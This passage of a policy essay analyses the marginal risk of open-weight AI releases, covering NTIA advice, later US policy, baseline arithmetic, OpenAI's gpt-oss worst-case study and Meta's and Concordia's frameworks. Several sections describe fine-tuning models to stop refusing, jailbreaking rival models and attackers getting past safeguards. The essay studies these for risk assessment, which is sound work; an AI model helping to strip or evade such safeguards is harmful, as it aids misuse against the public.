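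The NTIA proposed watching closed models, which usually reach a new capability first. It called the time until open models catch up the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it. If a closed model began to give real help with a weapon, officials would have that long to decide what to do about open models.

Commenters disagreed about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, thought the gap was shrinking. An open model had taken about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, but Llama 2 rivalled GPT-3.5 after only eight months. Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI said no general estimate was possible or reliable.

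Eight months would be a short time for a government that had yet to hire the people to monitor the models. The agency also did not discuss how the closed model that provides the warning raises the baseline against which open models are compared. If that model's safeguards are easy to get around, then by the time officials have evidence of danger, an open release with the same abilities may add little risk under the first condition, even though the total risk has gone up. The warning supports restricting open weights in particular only if the closed model's safeguards work.

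### What became of the advice

On 20 January 2025, less than six months after the report came out, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had commissioned it. The report was advice to the previous president, so it contained nothing to repeal.

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which left the choice between open and closed release to developers and told the government to support open models. This followed one part of the NTIA's advice, its recommendation of subsidies and research to increase the benefits of openness. Testing continued at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which the plan told to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. That September the centre published an evaluation of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

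In 2026 the government returned to testing models before release. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give officials early access to their most advanced models to check for cybersecurity risks. In early August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the policy as saying that it would not apply to open-weight models. About a week later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026), relying on a report in WIRED, described a plan to include open models once they matched the abilities of the leading closed ones.

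An exemption for weaker open models fits the idea of a runway, because officials who test the leading closed models see new capabilities before they appear in open ones. The exemption would stop making sense once an open model caught up, since a developer can repair or withdraw a dangerous closed model but can't recall an open one. The reported change would address that, but its threshold is based on the model's capability, with no comparison to a baseline, and the administration may not have adopted the change. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House did not publish the scheme after finalising it in August, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains indicators and thresholds like those the NTIA proposed.

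That summer also showed how the government can restrict a closed model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, available to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The NTIA had mentioned export law as one possible basis for restricting weights. But a developer cannot switch off weights it has already published, and Khawam argues that controls can work only at other points in the supply chain.

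It is still unclear whether the government may stop someone from publishing weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends that any licensing system protect speech either way. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. The bill would give the government the power to act that the NTIA wanted it to keep in reserve.

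Much of the attention in Congress had moved to Chinese open-weight models. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In mid-October, Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases, but no blanket ban.

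In 2024 the NTIA suggested monitoring, among other things, how widely a model spreads. The best evidence on how far monitoring had progressed comes from a report of 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The committee found that American businesses were already using Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use was "hard to track", and it titled one group of recommendations "Know What Is Running". It also warned that ordinary evaluations might miss some of the ways these models behave differently. Its main concern was dependence on a rival country, which the 2023 warnings had hardly mentioned, and its preferred remedy was a competitive American open-weight model.

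In the 2024 consultation, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told the NTIA that the government should consider specific policies for open models only as it came to understand their marginal risk better. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the group was urging lawmakers to keep those models available, pointing to the money they save businesses across the economy.

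## 2024 to 2026: the dispute over what to compare with

In January 2025, 96 experts published the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that governments had agreed to support after a 2023 summit. It recorded a "high-level consensus", formed since the previous May, that people should judge openness by its marginal risk. The review brought together people who had disagreed in 2023. Bengio chaired it, Russell was a senior adviser, and the writing group included Elizabeth Seger as well as Kapoor and Bommasani.

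The *International AI Safety Report* defined marginal risk relative to a baseline but did not settle which baseline to use. One passage compared open release with "closed models or existing technology", while a list of definitions mentioned only "a relevant baseline" and gave technology without AI as its example. The report also called studies of marginal risk "uplift studies" and illustrated them with a comparison between chatbots and the internet, which leaves out the difference between open and closed models. It acknowledged that most research did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models.

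They also attached the condition that companies or regulators first decide how much risk is tolerable and keep that level stable. Otherwise, a series of small increases in risk, each accepted on its own, might add up to the release of something unacceptably dangerous.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, is less favourable to the method. Its chapter on open-weight models does not mention a consensus and presents marginal risk as "one approach" that is "complex in practice". The warning about small increases is now one of the chapter's key points, whereas in 2025 it appeared only in the body. The report does not explain the new wording, so the wording is weak evidence that experts had changed their minds. By then, though, several papers had criticised the baselines people were using.

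### Ten releases, each within the limit

Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises risk by no more than 15% over the models already available, and each new open model raises it by 10%. With these invented figures, every model passes, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1^10).

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
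|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 10% | 159% |

If each release instead added a fixed amount, equal to a tenth of the original risk, ten releases would still double it.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* argues that under a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the objection to open weights. It calls justifying an open release by comparing it with the previous one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

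One reply is to fix the baseline at a date. In the example, a regulator who measured every model against the starting point would stop the second release, at 21%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses such a baseline, a world where attackers make no significant use of AI.

A fixed baseline gets harder to estimate each year, as fewer people work without AI and the data on what people can do without it gets older. It can also exaggerate how much risk refusing a release would prevent. By the tenth release, risk is 159% above the fixed baseline, but nine of the models are already in circulation, so refusing the tenth would prevent an increase equal to only 24% of the original risk.

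A regulator therefore needs both comparisons. Comparing a release with the latest models shows how much difference refusing it would make, and comparing it with a fixed date shows whether the accumulated risk has become intolerable. If it has, stopping the next release may not be the best remedy. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* noted that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. In the example, defences that cut the risk by about 9% after each release would cancel the growth.

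The framework by Tse and colleagues, which the Chinese developer Z.AI helped write, combines the two. It bases the amount of testing on how a new open model compares with the best closed ones, and recommends that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. A review like this works only if the developer has said how much risk is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it assessed below 25% on defining tolerable risk in terms outsiders could verify.

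### Other developers' models as an excuse

A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, objects that the concept lets developers use each other as an excuse. It gives the example of a badly secured laboratory with a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, and argues that the existence of other careless laboratories would be a poor excuse for running it.

However, this laboratory also fails the marginal test. If a second laboratory opens with the same independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one pandemic in a month rises from 1% to 1.99%. The second laboratory's marginal risk is 0.99 percentage points, almost as large as its absolute risk.

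The objection is stronger when disaster is likely anyway. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* proposed an example with three developers and an independent 80% chance for each. If that is each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 99.2%. Stopping any one of them would lower it only to 96%, so each could claim to add just 3.2 percentage points.

Misuse of open weights differs from both examples because an attacker may need only one capable model, so a second could add very little risk, even if attacks are rare. According to Williams and colleagues, this would be true only if attackers knew about the first model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For example, an attacker might not know that an obscure model can help, and get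 help only once a well-known model can provide it. Accidents differ from misuse because the harm from bad medical advice, for instance, grows with the number of people who receive it, whatever other models exist.

Even a true marginal risk of zero may not remove responsibility. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the worker's disease. Each mine's operator could truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

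The best reply is that blame and prevention are separate questions. A government deciding whether to stop a release needs to know what that would prevent, which may be nothing even if the developer deserves blame. But a rule covering many developers might prevent a great deal even if stopping any one of them would not, so a government considering such a rule should estimate the marginal risk of all the releases it would cover. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if this calculation is left to individual companies, each might behave recklessly, partly because it expects its competitors to.

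### The answer depends on closed safeguards

Using closed models as the baseline creates a different problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1% of attackers succeed with a search engine and 5% succeed with a capable model that answers all their questions. A closed version of the model blocks some attackers, who fall back on search, while an open version blocks nobody.

| Share of attackers the closed model stops | Success with the closed model | Success with the open model | Added by open release |
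|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4% | 5% | 3.6 points |
| 50% | 3.0% | 5% | 2.0 points |
| 10% | 4.6% | 5% | 0.4 points |

In the first row, nine-tenths of attackers have a 1% chance and one-tenth have a 5% chance, which averages 1.4%. The last column is the share that the safeguards stop multiplied by 4 points, the advantage the model gives over search. Halving either the share stopped or the advantage halves the result, so the marginal risk of an open model depends as much on a closed competitor's safeguards as on what the open model can do.

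So a closed developer with poor safeguards makes open release look harmless. In the last row, the release adds only 0.4 points, but 4.6% of attackers were already succeeding.

A defender of the test can reply that this is the right answer to a narrow question. When closed safeguards are that poor, restricting the open model would prevent little, and fixing the closed one would do more good. The reply is sound, but if the closed developer improves its safeguards only after someone publishes the open weights, attackers can use the open model instead and the improvement achieves very little. An assessment should therefore also consider the safeguards a closed developer could reasonably put in place. Kapoor and colleagues allowed for hypothetical baselines of this kind.

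Nobody knows which row best describes real models. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, tests show that sophisticated attackers can get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. This doesn't mean the middle row is correct, because the figure appears beside results on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. A model's resistance to that may differ from its resistance to a request for help with a weapon.

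The number of attempts also matters. If a safeguard stops 90% of requests, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through, it will stop only 35% of people who try ten times. In the example, success with the closed model would then be 3.6%, and open release would add 1.4 percentage points instead of 3.6. A developer can stop more people by closing suspicious accounts early, so the relevant figure is the share of determined people who fail. Outsiders will struggle to measure this because, as Williams and colleagues point out, companies may keep some safeguards secret and a model's behaviour may not reveal them all.

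These measurements matter more when open models are close behind closed ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. With that lag, a more capable closed model will usually exist when an open one comes out, so the comparison depends mostly on how well the closed model's safeguards work.

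### Equal risk today, unequal risk later

A comparison made on the day of release can also miss what happens later, because a developer can repair or withdraw a closed model but cannot recall published weights. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* noted that even Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, fits on a USB stick. Tse and colleagues add that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo an open release.

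In the case shown in the last row of the table, if 1,000 people a year attempt an attack, 46 would succeed with the closed model in the first year and 50 with the open one, a difference of four. If the closed developer then improves its safeguards so that they stop 90% of attackers, successes with the closed model would fall to 14 a year, while those with the open model would stay at 50. Over five years, the totals would be 102 and 250. The difference would be 148, compared with 20 if the first year's gap had stayed the same.

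The strongest reply is that this calculation assumes nobody else publishes a similar model. If another developer does so after a year, attackers can use that model to get around the improved safeguards, and the difference over five years shrinks back to four. This case may be more realistic when open models are only months behind. But each developer can make the same argument about the next one, so the argument again supports a common rule better than it supports any single release.

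Releasing a closed model is not perfectly reversible either, because someone could steal the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025. Hosting sites can remove an open model, which deters casual users but not determined ones. Permanence also benefits people who depend on a model. When Anthropic switched off two closed models in June 2026, its customers lost access at once, whereas someone who has already downloaded a model's weights can keep using them.

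Irreversibility is therefore a reason to require a wider safety margin for open models. Tse and colleagues recommend doing this by treating an open model as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They leave the size of the margin to judgement.

### Who must prove what

Kapoor and colleagues wanted evidence of marginal risk before governments imposed heavy burdens on open developers. *Beyond the Binary* instead puts the burden of proof on the developer, proposing that decisions about openness rest on "demonstrated safety". Who bears that burden can affect what an assessment covers. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. They would probably have included it if they had put the burden of proof on developers.

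Either rule can work for common harms, because researchers can count victims. It is much harder to meet a burden of proof about a rare catastrophe. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, developed a method for estimating such a risk from test results. It covers only one danger, an individual or very small group engineering a virus to start an epidemic. The model has six parameters:

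1. The number of people in each of three groups: those with doctorates in laboratory biology, those with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and others.
2. The share of each group who could make the virus in a laboratory.
3. The effect of obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the police and the screening of DNA orders.
4. The share who would try in a given year.
5. The chance that an attack grows into an epidemic.
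6. The number of deaths if it does.

The first five give the yearly probability of an epidemic, and the sixth converts it into expected deaths. Righetti took the values from past cases of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

The AI scenario starts from hypothetical results of two possible future tests. In the first, a randomised trial, AI would enable an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. In the second, a panel like RAND's would find that AI helps produce satisfactory attack plans.

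| Estimate | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates able to make the virus | 20% | 40% |
| Science graduates able to make it | 1% | 11% |
| Others able to make it | 0.1% | 1% |
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. This is largely because most of the additional people do not have biology doctorates, and Righetti assumes that people without them are less likely to try. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the rate of attempts in this group.

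The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range for the yearly chance is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help and 0.15% to 13% with it. The same unknowns, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic, raise or lower both estimates together, so the overlap between the ranges does not imply that AI might make no difference. Six subject experts and five expert forecasters reviewed the work and gave their own figures. Their median estimate of the yearly chance rose from 0.1% without the AI help to 0.6% with it, and their figure for additional expected deaths was about 6,000 a year, half of Righetti's 12,000. Their broad agreement is not fully independent support, because they were reviewing Righetti's analysis.

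If numbers like these are roughly right, whichever side bears a strict burden of proof will usually fail to meet it. Advocates of restriction could not rely on past attacks, because ten years without an epidemic has a probability of 98.5% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher one, so a quiet decade would barely help distinguish the two rates. A developer could show that a model is safe if it plainly cannot help anyone, but if it gives some help, ruling out a small but dangerous uplift would take a very large trial.

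It is more practical to ask both sides for estimates and compare the expected harm with the expected benefits. Righetti values the additional deaths at about $100 billion a year. A restriction that prevented them at a lower cost would be worthwhile, even though such an epidemic would be unlikely in any given year with or without it. The developer should still do much of the testing, because it has the model first and can test it before an irreversible decision. That is a reason to require evidence from developers even if one thinks restrictions need a strong justification.

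This method estimates the effect of AI help in general, so applying it to open weights requires the earlier arithmetic about safeguards. If closed safeguards would stop 90% of misuse, publishing the weights would account for about 10,800 of the 12,000 additional deaths. If they would stop only 10%, publishing the weights would account for about 1,200. Righetti did not make this calculation. It assumes that expected deaths rise in proportion to the number of attackers who get help.

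### Why critics need a baseline too

Regulators outside AI also compare new risks with existing ones. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art. The parallel is imperfect because a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new open model joins those already in circulation. Still, the principle shows that the AI industry did not simply invent risk comparison as an excuse.

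Defenders of marginal risk have a better argument against abandoning baselines altogether. A chemistry textbook can help a poisoner, and a search engine can help the poisoner find it. If that were enough to justify restriction, libraries and search engines should be restricted too. Most people would reject that conclusion, partly because these sources are so useful and partly on grounds of marginal risk, since closing one library would leave the same books in others.

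Critics could avoid this problem by setting a high absolute threshold, such as restricting anything that enables one science graduate in ten to make a pandemic virus. This rule would not restrict libraries and search engines, since Righetti estimates that only about 1% of these graduates could make one without AI help. It also would not depend on how good closed safeguards are or how many open models are available. But some graduates could make the virus without the model, so a tester would still need a control group to find out how many the model enabled.

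## 2025 to 2026: developers apply the test to their own releases

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before publishing the weights, it considered both questions that had divided people since 2023. It assumed that somebody would remove the safeguards, as Harris and Gopal's team had warned, and measured how much the altered model would add to what people could already get. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. All five authors worked at OpenAI, and their results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

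Developers of other recent open models had estimated harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that this refusal rate describes the model as released, which a determined attacker can retrain before using it.

### Testing a model that no longer refuses

OpenAI trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to stop refusing requests. This brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without making the model worse at general science questions. OpenAI trained other versions further on biology or hacking. It did not release any of these versions.

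OpenAI imagined an attacker much better equipped than the people in the 2023 demonstrations. Harris had described a few hours' work costing $800. OpenAI assumed a team with machine-learning expertise, its own data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. If such a team could get little dangerous help from gpt-oss, most attackers would get even less.

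Still, OpenAI's "worst case" was only the worst model it managed to produce. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and the hacking practice included no undiscovered flaws in real software. An attacker might also teach the model dangerous material that OpenAI had kept out of its original training.

When it first trained gpt-oss, OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biological data. To test whether this limited the model's ability in biology, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biological data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict, so the reduction seems to have had little effect. Removing such data almost entirely might work better.

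### What the altered model added in biology

OpenAI ran four tests itself and four more with SecureBio, where some of the hackathon's authors had been based. The tests had the models answer questions and did not measure whether people did better with their help. For comparison, OpenAI used three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of its own closed model o3 that did not refuse to answer.

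| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that people rarely write down | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written answers about the stages of a biological attack | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
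| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |

The last row leaves out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking because their developers released them after SecureBio had finished its analysis.

Human experts scored about 20% on the written answers about attacks. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but the altered version beat the experts. A developer that measured only refusals would have missed this. A strong expert scored 54% on published protocols, and the altered model stayed below that even after training aimed at this weakness.

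OpenAI did not give the other open models the extra training it gave gpt-oss. It used jailbreaks to get past their refusals. To approximate DeepSeek R1 with a browser, it tested a commercial product that appeared to be built on R1. The comparison therefore probably overstates gpt-oss's lead. The fairest comparison was with the released version of gpt-oss without a browser, and at least one other open model scored about as well as that version on most tests.

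Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss posed "minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models". That is a reasonable reading of most of the table, but gpt-oss's lead on the test of unpublished protocols was statistically significant. Experts wrote those questions from their own laboratory work so that no model could find the answers online, which makes this the test closest to hands-on help.

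### What it added in hacking

The hacking tests used puzzles from security competitions and five simulated computer networks. Extra training raised gpt-oss's score on professional-level puzzles slightly, but within the margin of error, and o3 scored higher than every version of gpt-oss. On the simulated networks, all the models failed every time unless OpenAI gave them hints.

An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. They thought that many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching published code for flaws on its own machines, but would probably deter someone trying to avoid detection on a live system.

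Removing refusals did not improve the results here, because the original model had never refused these exercises. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too early. These weaknesses also affect ordinary customers, and developers work to fix them in every new model, so the result was likely to become outdated quickly.

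OpenAI compared the hacking scores only with those of its closed model o3. Its finding that gpt-oss added little to the open models already available therefore applies only to biology. For cyberattacks, OpenAI did not test the NTIA's third condition, which concerns weights already published.

### A comparison and a fixed limit

OpenAI also had a limit that did not depend on what competitors had released. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model has "High" biological capability if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" that allows them to create known biological threats. This limit still has a baseline, because "counterfactual" uplift is measured against what a novice could do without the model. For AI research, the baseline is what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024.

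OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. If gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it should also be below High, provided the tests reflect the actual danger. Comparing the two models therefore let OpenAI check gpt-oss against the fixed limit without running a trial on novices.

This reasoning is stronger for hacking than for biology. Wallace and colleagues put existing models "solidly below" the cybersecurity limit. In biology, the altered gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High three weeks before the release, so the limit was evidently within reach of the best closed systems by then. A model about as good as o3 may still have been below it, but by a smaller margin than the abstract's statement that gpt-oss "underperforms" o3 suggests.

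The scores also do not directly measure what OpenAI wanted to know, because a lead of 3 to 5 points over DeepSeek R1 cannot be converted into a number of additional people able to make a pathogen. Wallace and colleagues called the marginal risk small but the results noisy, with some margins of error several points wide.

The evidence on biology and hacking risks supported releasing this model in August 2025, but it didn't justify open releases in general. Wallace and colleagues warned that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could reach the High level through steps that each looked small. They also thought that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace.

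### A closed model that refuses nothing

In biology, OpenAI used the version of o3 without refusals to represent the most an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. This minimized the difference between open and closed models, which Gopal and colleagues had maximized by comparing their altered model with one that almost always refused.

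Using a closed model without refusals as the baseline is equivalent to assuming, in the previous section's calculation, that its safeguards stop no attackers. Comparing scores with that model can show whether an open release is more capable than the best closed model, but not whether it gives that capability to people whom a closed developer would have blocked. If o3's actual safeguards stop most attackers, gpt-oss could add substantial risk even if it scored below o3 on every test.

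Better safeguards on closed models would not necessarily have made gpt-oss a dangerous release, though, because OpenAI also compared it with other open models. An attacker whose requests o3 refused could download DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 and remove the refusals. If those models were nearly as capable as gpt-oss, its release gave that attacker little extra help. In biology, the case for release therefore rests mainly on the comparison with open models, and OpenAI's result might have been different if the Chinese companies had not published their models.

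In the hacking exercises, OpenAI used the ordinary version of o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time, so the closed model's refusals made almost no difference. But the exercises were lawful puzzles and simulations, so the low rate is poor evidence of how o3 would respond if a customer asked it to attack a real company.

### Meta's two frameworks

Meta's models had prompted most of the 2023 warnings. The company's first policy on severe risks set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Under this comparative wording, a rival's release could bring a model below the threshold without making it any less capable, because neither model uniquely enables an attack that both make possible.

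The April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* mostly drops this test. A model is now "high" risk if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario that leads to catastrophe, such as small groups with little skill succeeding at complex biological work. Meta may deploy such a model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". The word "uniquely" remains in one part of the definition of "critical" risk, the highest level. A model that is not rated critical because a rival could do the same thing might still be high risk and need safeguards before deployment.

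The April framework uses a different kind of comparison. Meta considers only catastrophes that are "net new", meaning that people could not cause them at the same scale or cost, or with the same skills, using existing tools but no general-purpose AI. In the hacking scenarios, the cost of an attack has to fall well below what is feasible without the most advanced AI. This baseline is close to the pre-AI one that critics of marginal risk had asked for, and it doesn't change when a competitor releases a new model. Meta also uses the comparison to decide which harms to consider before anyone tests a model, so a developer applying it does not have to show that each release adds something.

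Meta also compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models from Meta and other companies. It uses these models to anticipate risks, choose tests and give readers context for the results. The thresholds contain no exception for a danger that a competitor's model already poses.

Meta said in April that it applied the same standards to open releases, API access and closed products. This can be compatible with the advice that open models need a wider safety margin, despite the apparent conflict. If the standard is the risk left after safeguards, and the assessor doesn't count safeguards that users can remove, the same standard is harder for open models to meet.

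### The case of Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found that Muse Spark, a 2026 model that was closed at the time, was likely to be high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards. The report judged the risk acceptable with safeguards when the model was deployed inside Meta's own assistant. In July 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* could not rule out high risk in chemistry and biology, or in cybersecurity, without safeguards.

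Meta returned to open weights in August, when it released Muse Glimmer and said it planned to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark within weeks, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the documentation Meta published with the model, rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, so releasing the weights was a straightforward application of the April rules. Zuckerberg gave different reasons in public. Fortune (2026) reported that he did not want a handful of companies to control powerful AI, and that he considered open American models critical to challenging Chinese ones.

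On 15 October, Meta made the harder decision to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark itself. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model had additional safety training because of the risks of open weights, that its safeguards were strong, and that it "met the thresholds our framework requires for release".

This could be true in at least two ways. Meta may have found that the model was below high risk even without safeguards, perhaps because better tests let it rule out what it could not in July. Or it may have counted the additional safety training as the safeguard that brought the risk down. That would be a serious problem, because fine-tuning can remove safety training, and OpenAI had shown with gpt-oss that this need not harm a model's other abilities. Meta did not explain which it was in the announcement,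 but referred readers to the model's documentation for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report.

The announcement also names a different policy, the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so Meta may not have used the April thresholds. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta kept a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, closed.

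### When a rival has already released something similar

Other developers have policies that let them relax their own rules in response to a competitor. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

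Anthropic included a similar provision in its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, reasoning that its own addition to the risk would then be small. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of that year was less specific, but said that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording may not match the rules at the end of 2026.

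Clauses like these make marginal risk part of policies that otherwise rely on fixed limits. They are easiest to defend when a competitor has published its weights, because publication cannot be undone. A competitor that has released a closed model with poor safeguards may later fix them. A company that had loosened its own filters in the meantime could then tighten them again, but it could not withdraw weights it had published. A competitor's badly protected closed model is therefore a poor reason for an open release.

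OpenAI did not need the exception for gpt-oss, which it judged to be below the High limit. A model that exceeds the limit but adds little to what rivals have already published would be harder to decide. Its weights would stay closed under a policy with only a fixed limit, but a purely comparative policy would allow the release. Under OpenAI's 2025 clause, release would depend on how the company interpreted "meaningfully".

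### Testing scaled to the closed frontier

The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.AI proposes how open-weight developers should combine these ideas. It recommends the approach OpenAI took with gpt-oss, and treats testing what a model can do after hostile fine-tuning as necessary before an open release.

How much further testing a developer should do depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring after release. A model that matches them needs standard tests and shared safety guidance. For a model well below them, a simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry and the open-model community are enough.

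This saves effort where a release would change little, but it ties the amount of testing to a moving baseline. Suppose models start to give real help with a weapon at a score of 50 on some test. If the best closed model scores 90, an open model that scores 60 would get only a simplified evaluation because it is well below the frontier, even though it is past the danger point. If the closed model's safeguards are good, the open model might be the first that attackers can use.

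Tse and colleagues do set fixed limits that could prevent this. They adopt "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses one. For models in a middle zone between safe and unacceptable, they recommend restricting access or releasing in stages. But a developer has to test a model thoroughly to find out which zone it is in, and light testing of models below the frontier makes it easier to miss that one has crossed a red line. It would be safer to set the amount of testing by whichever the model is closer to, the closed frontier or the danger point.

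The framework also makes the limit depend on how well a society can withstand the harm, for example through secure computer systems and screening of DNA orders. The same model could be acceptable in one place but not in another. A company could apply such a limit to a product it offers country by country, but people anywhere can download published weights. For a danger that crosses borders, such as an epidemic, the developer would have to consider the least prepared country.

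Tse and colleagues argue that the need for computing power concentrates misuse of the largest models among well-resourced groups. Muse Spark Open slightly weakens this argument, because Meta says this 816-billion-parameter model runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Fine-tuning it would take more computing power, but Tse and colleagues also note that one capable team can remove the safeguards and repost the result for everyone else.

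Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is an example of a staged approach. Citing risks of misuse, the company let vetted security partners test the model first. It then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging gives defenders time to prepare and lets a developer stop if the testers find something serious. This protection ends once the weights are published, so its value depends on the developer's willingness to stop before then.

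The framework repeats a criticism from the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. The report came out before gpt-oss, so the criticism is not evidence about how developers tested their models in 2026. OpenAI's study did compare gpt-oss with named open and closed models, but it had no human participants, so it could not measure uplift over a search engine.

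## 2025 to 2026: what trials and incidents show as models improve

In their 2024 trials, RAND and OpenAI found that AI models gave no clear advantage over the internet, but both tested models from 2023. By early 2025, OpenAI's closed model o3 was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. That result measures the model's capability, so researchers had to run new trials to learn whether a novice achieves more with such a model.

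### Six trials of newer models

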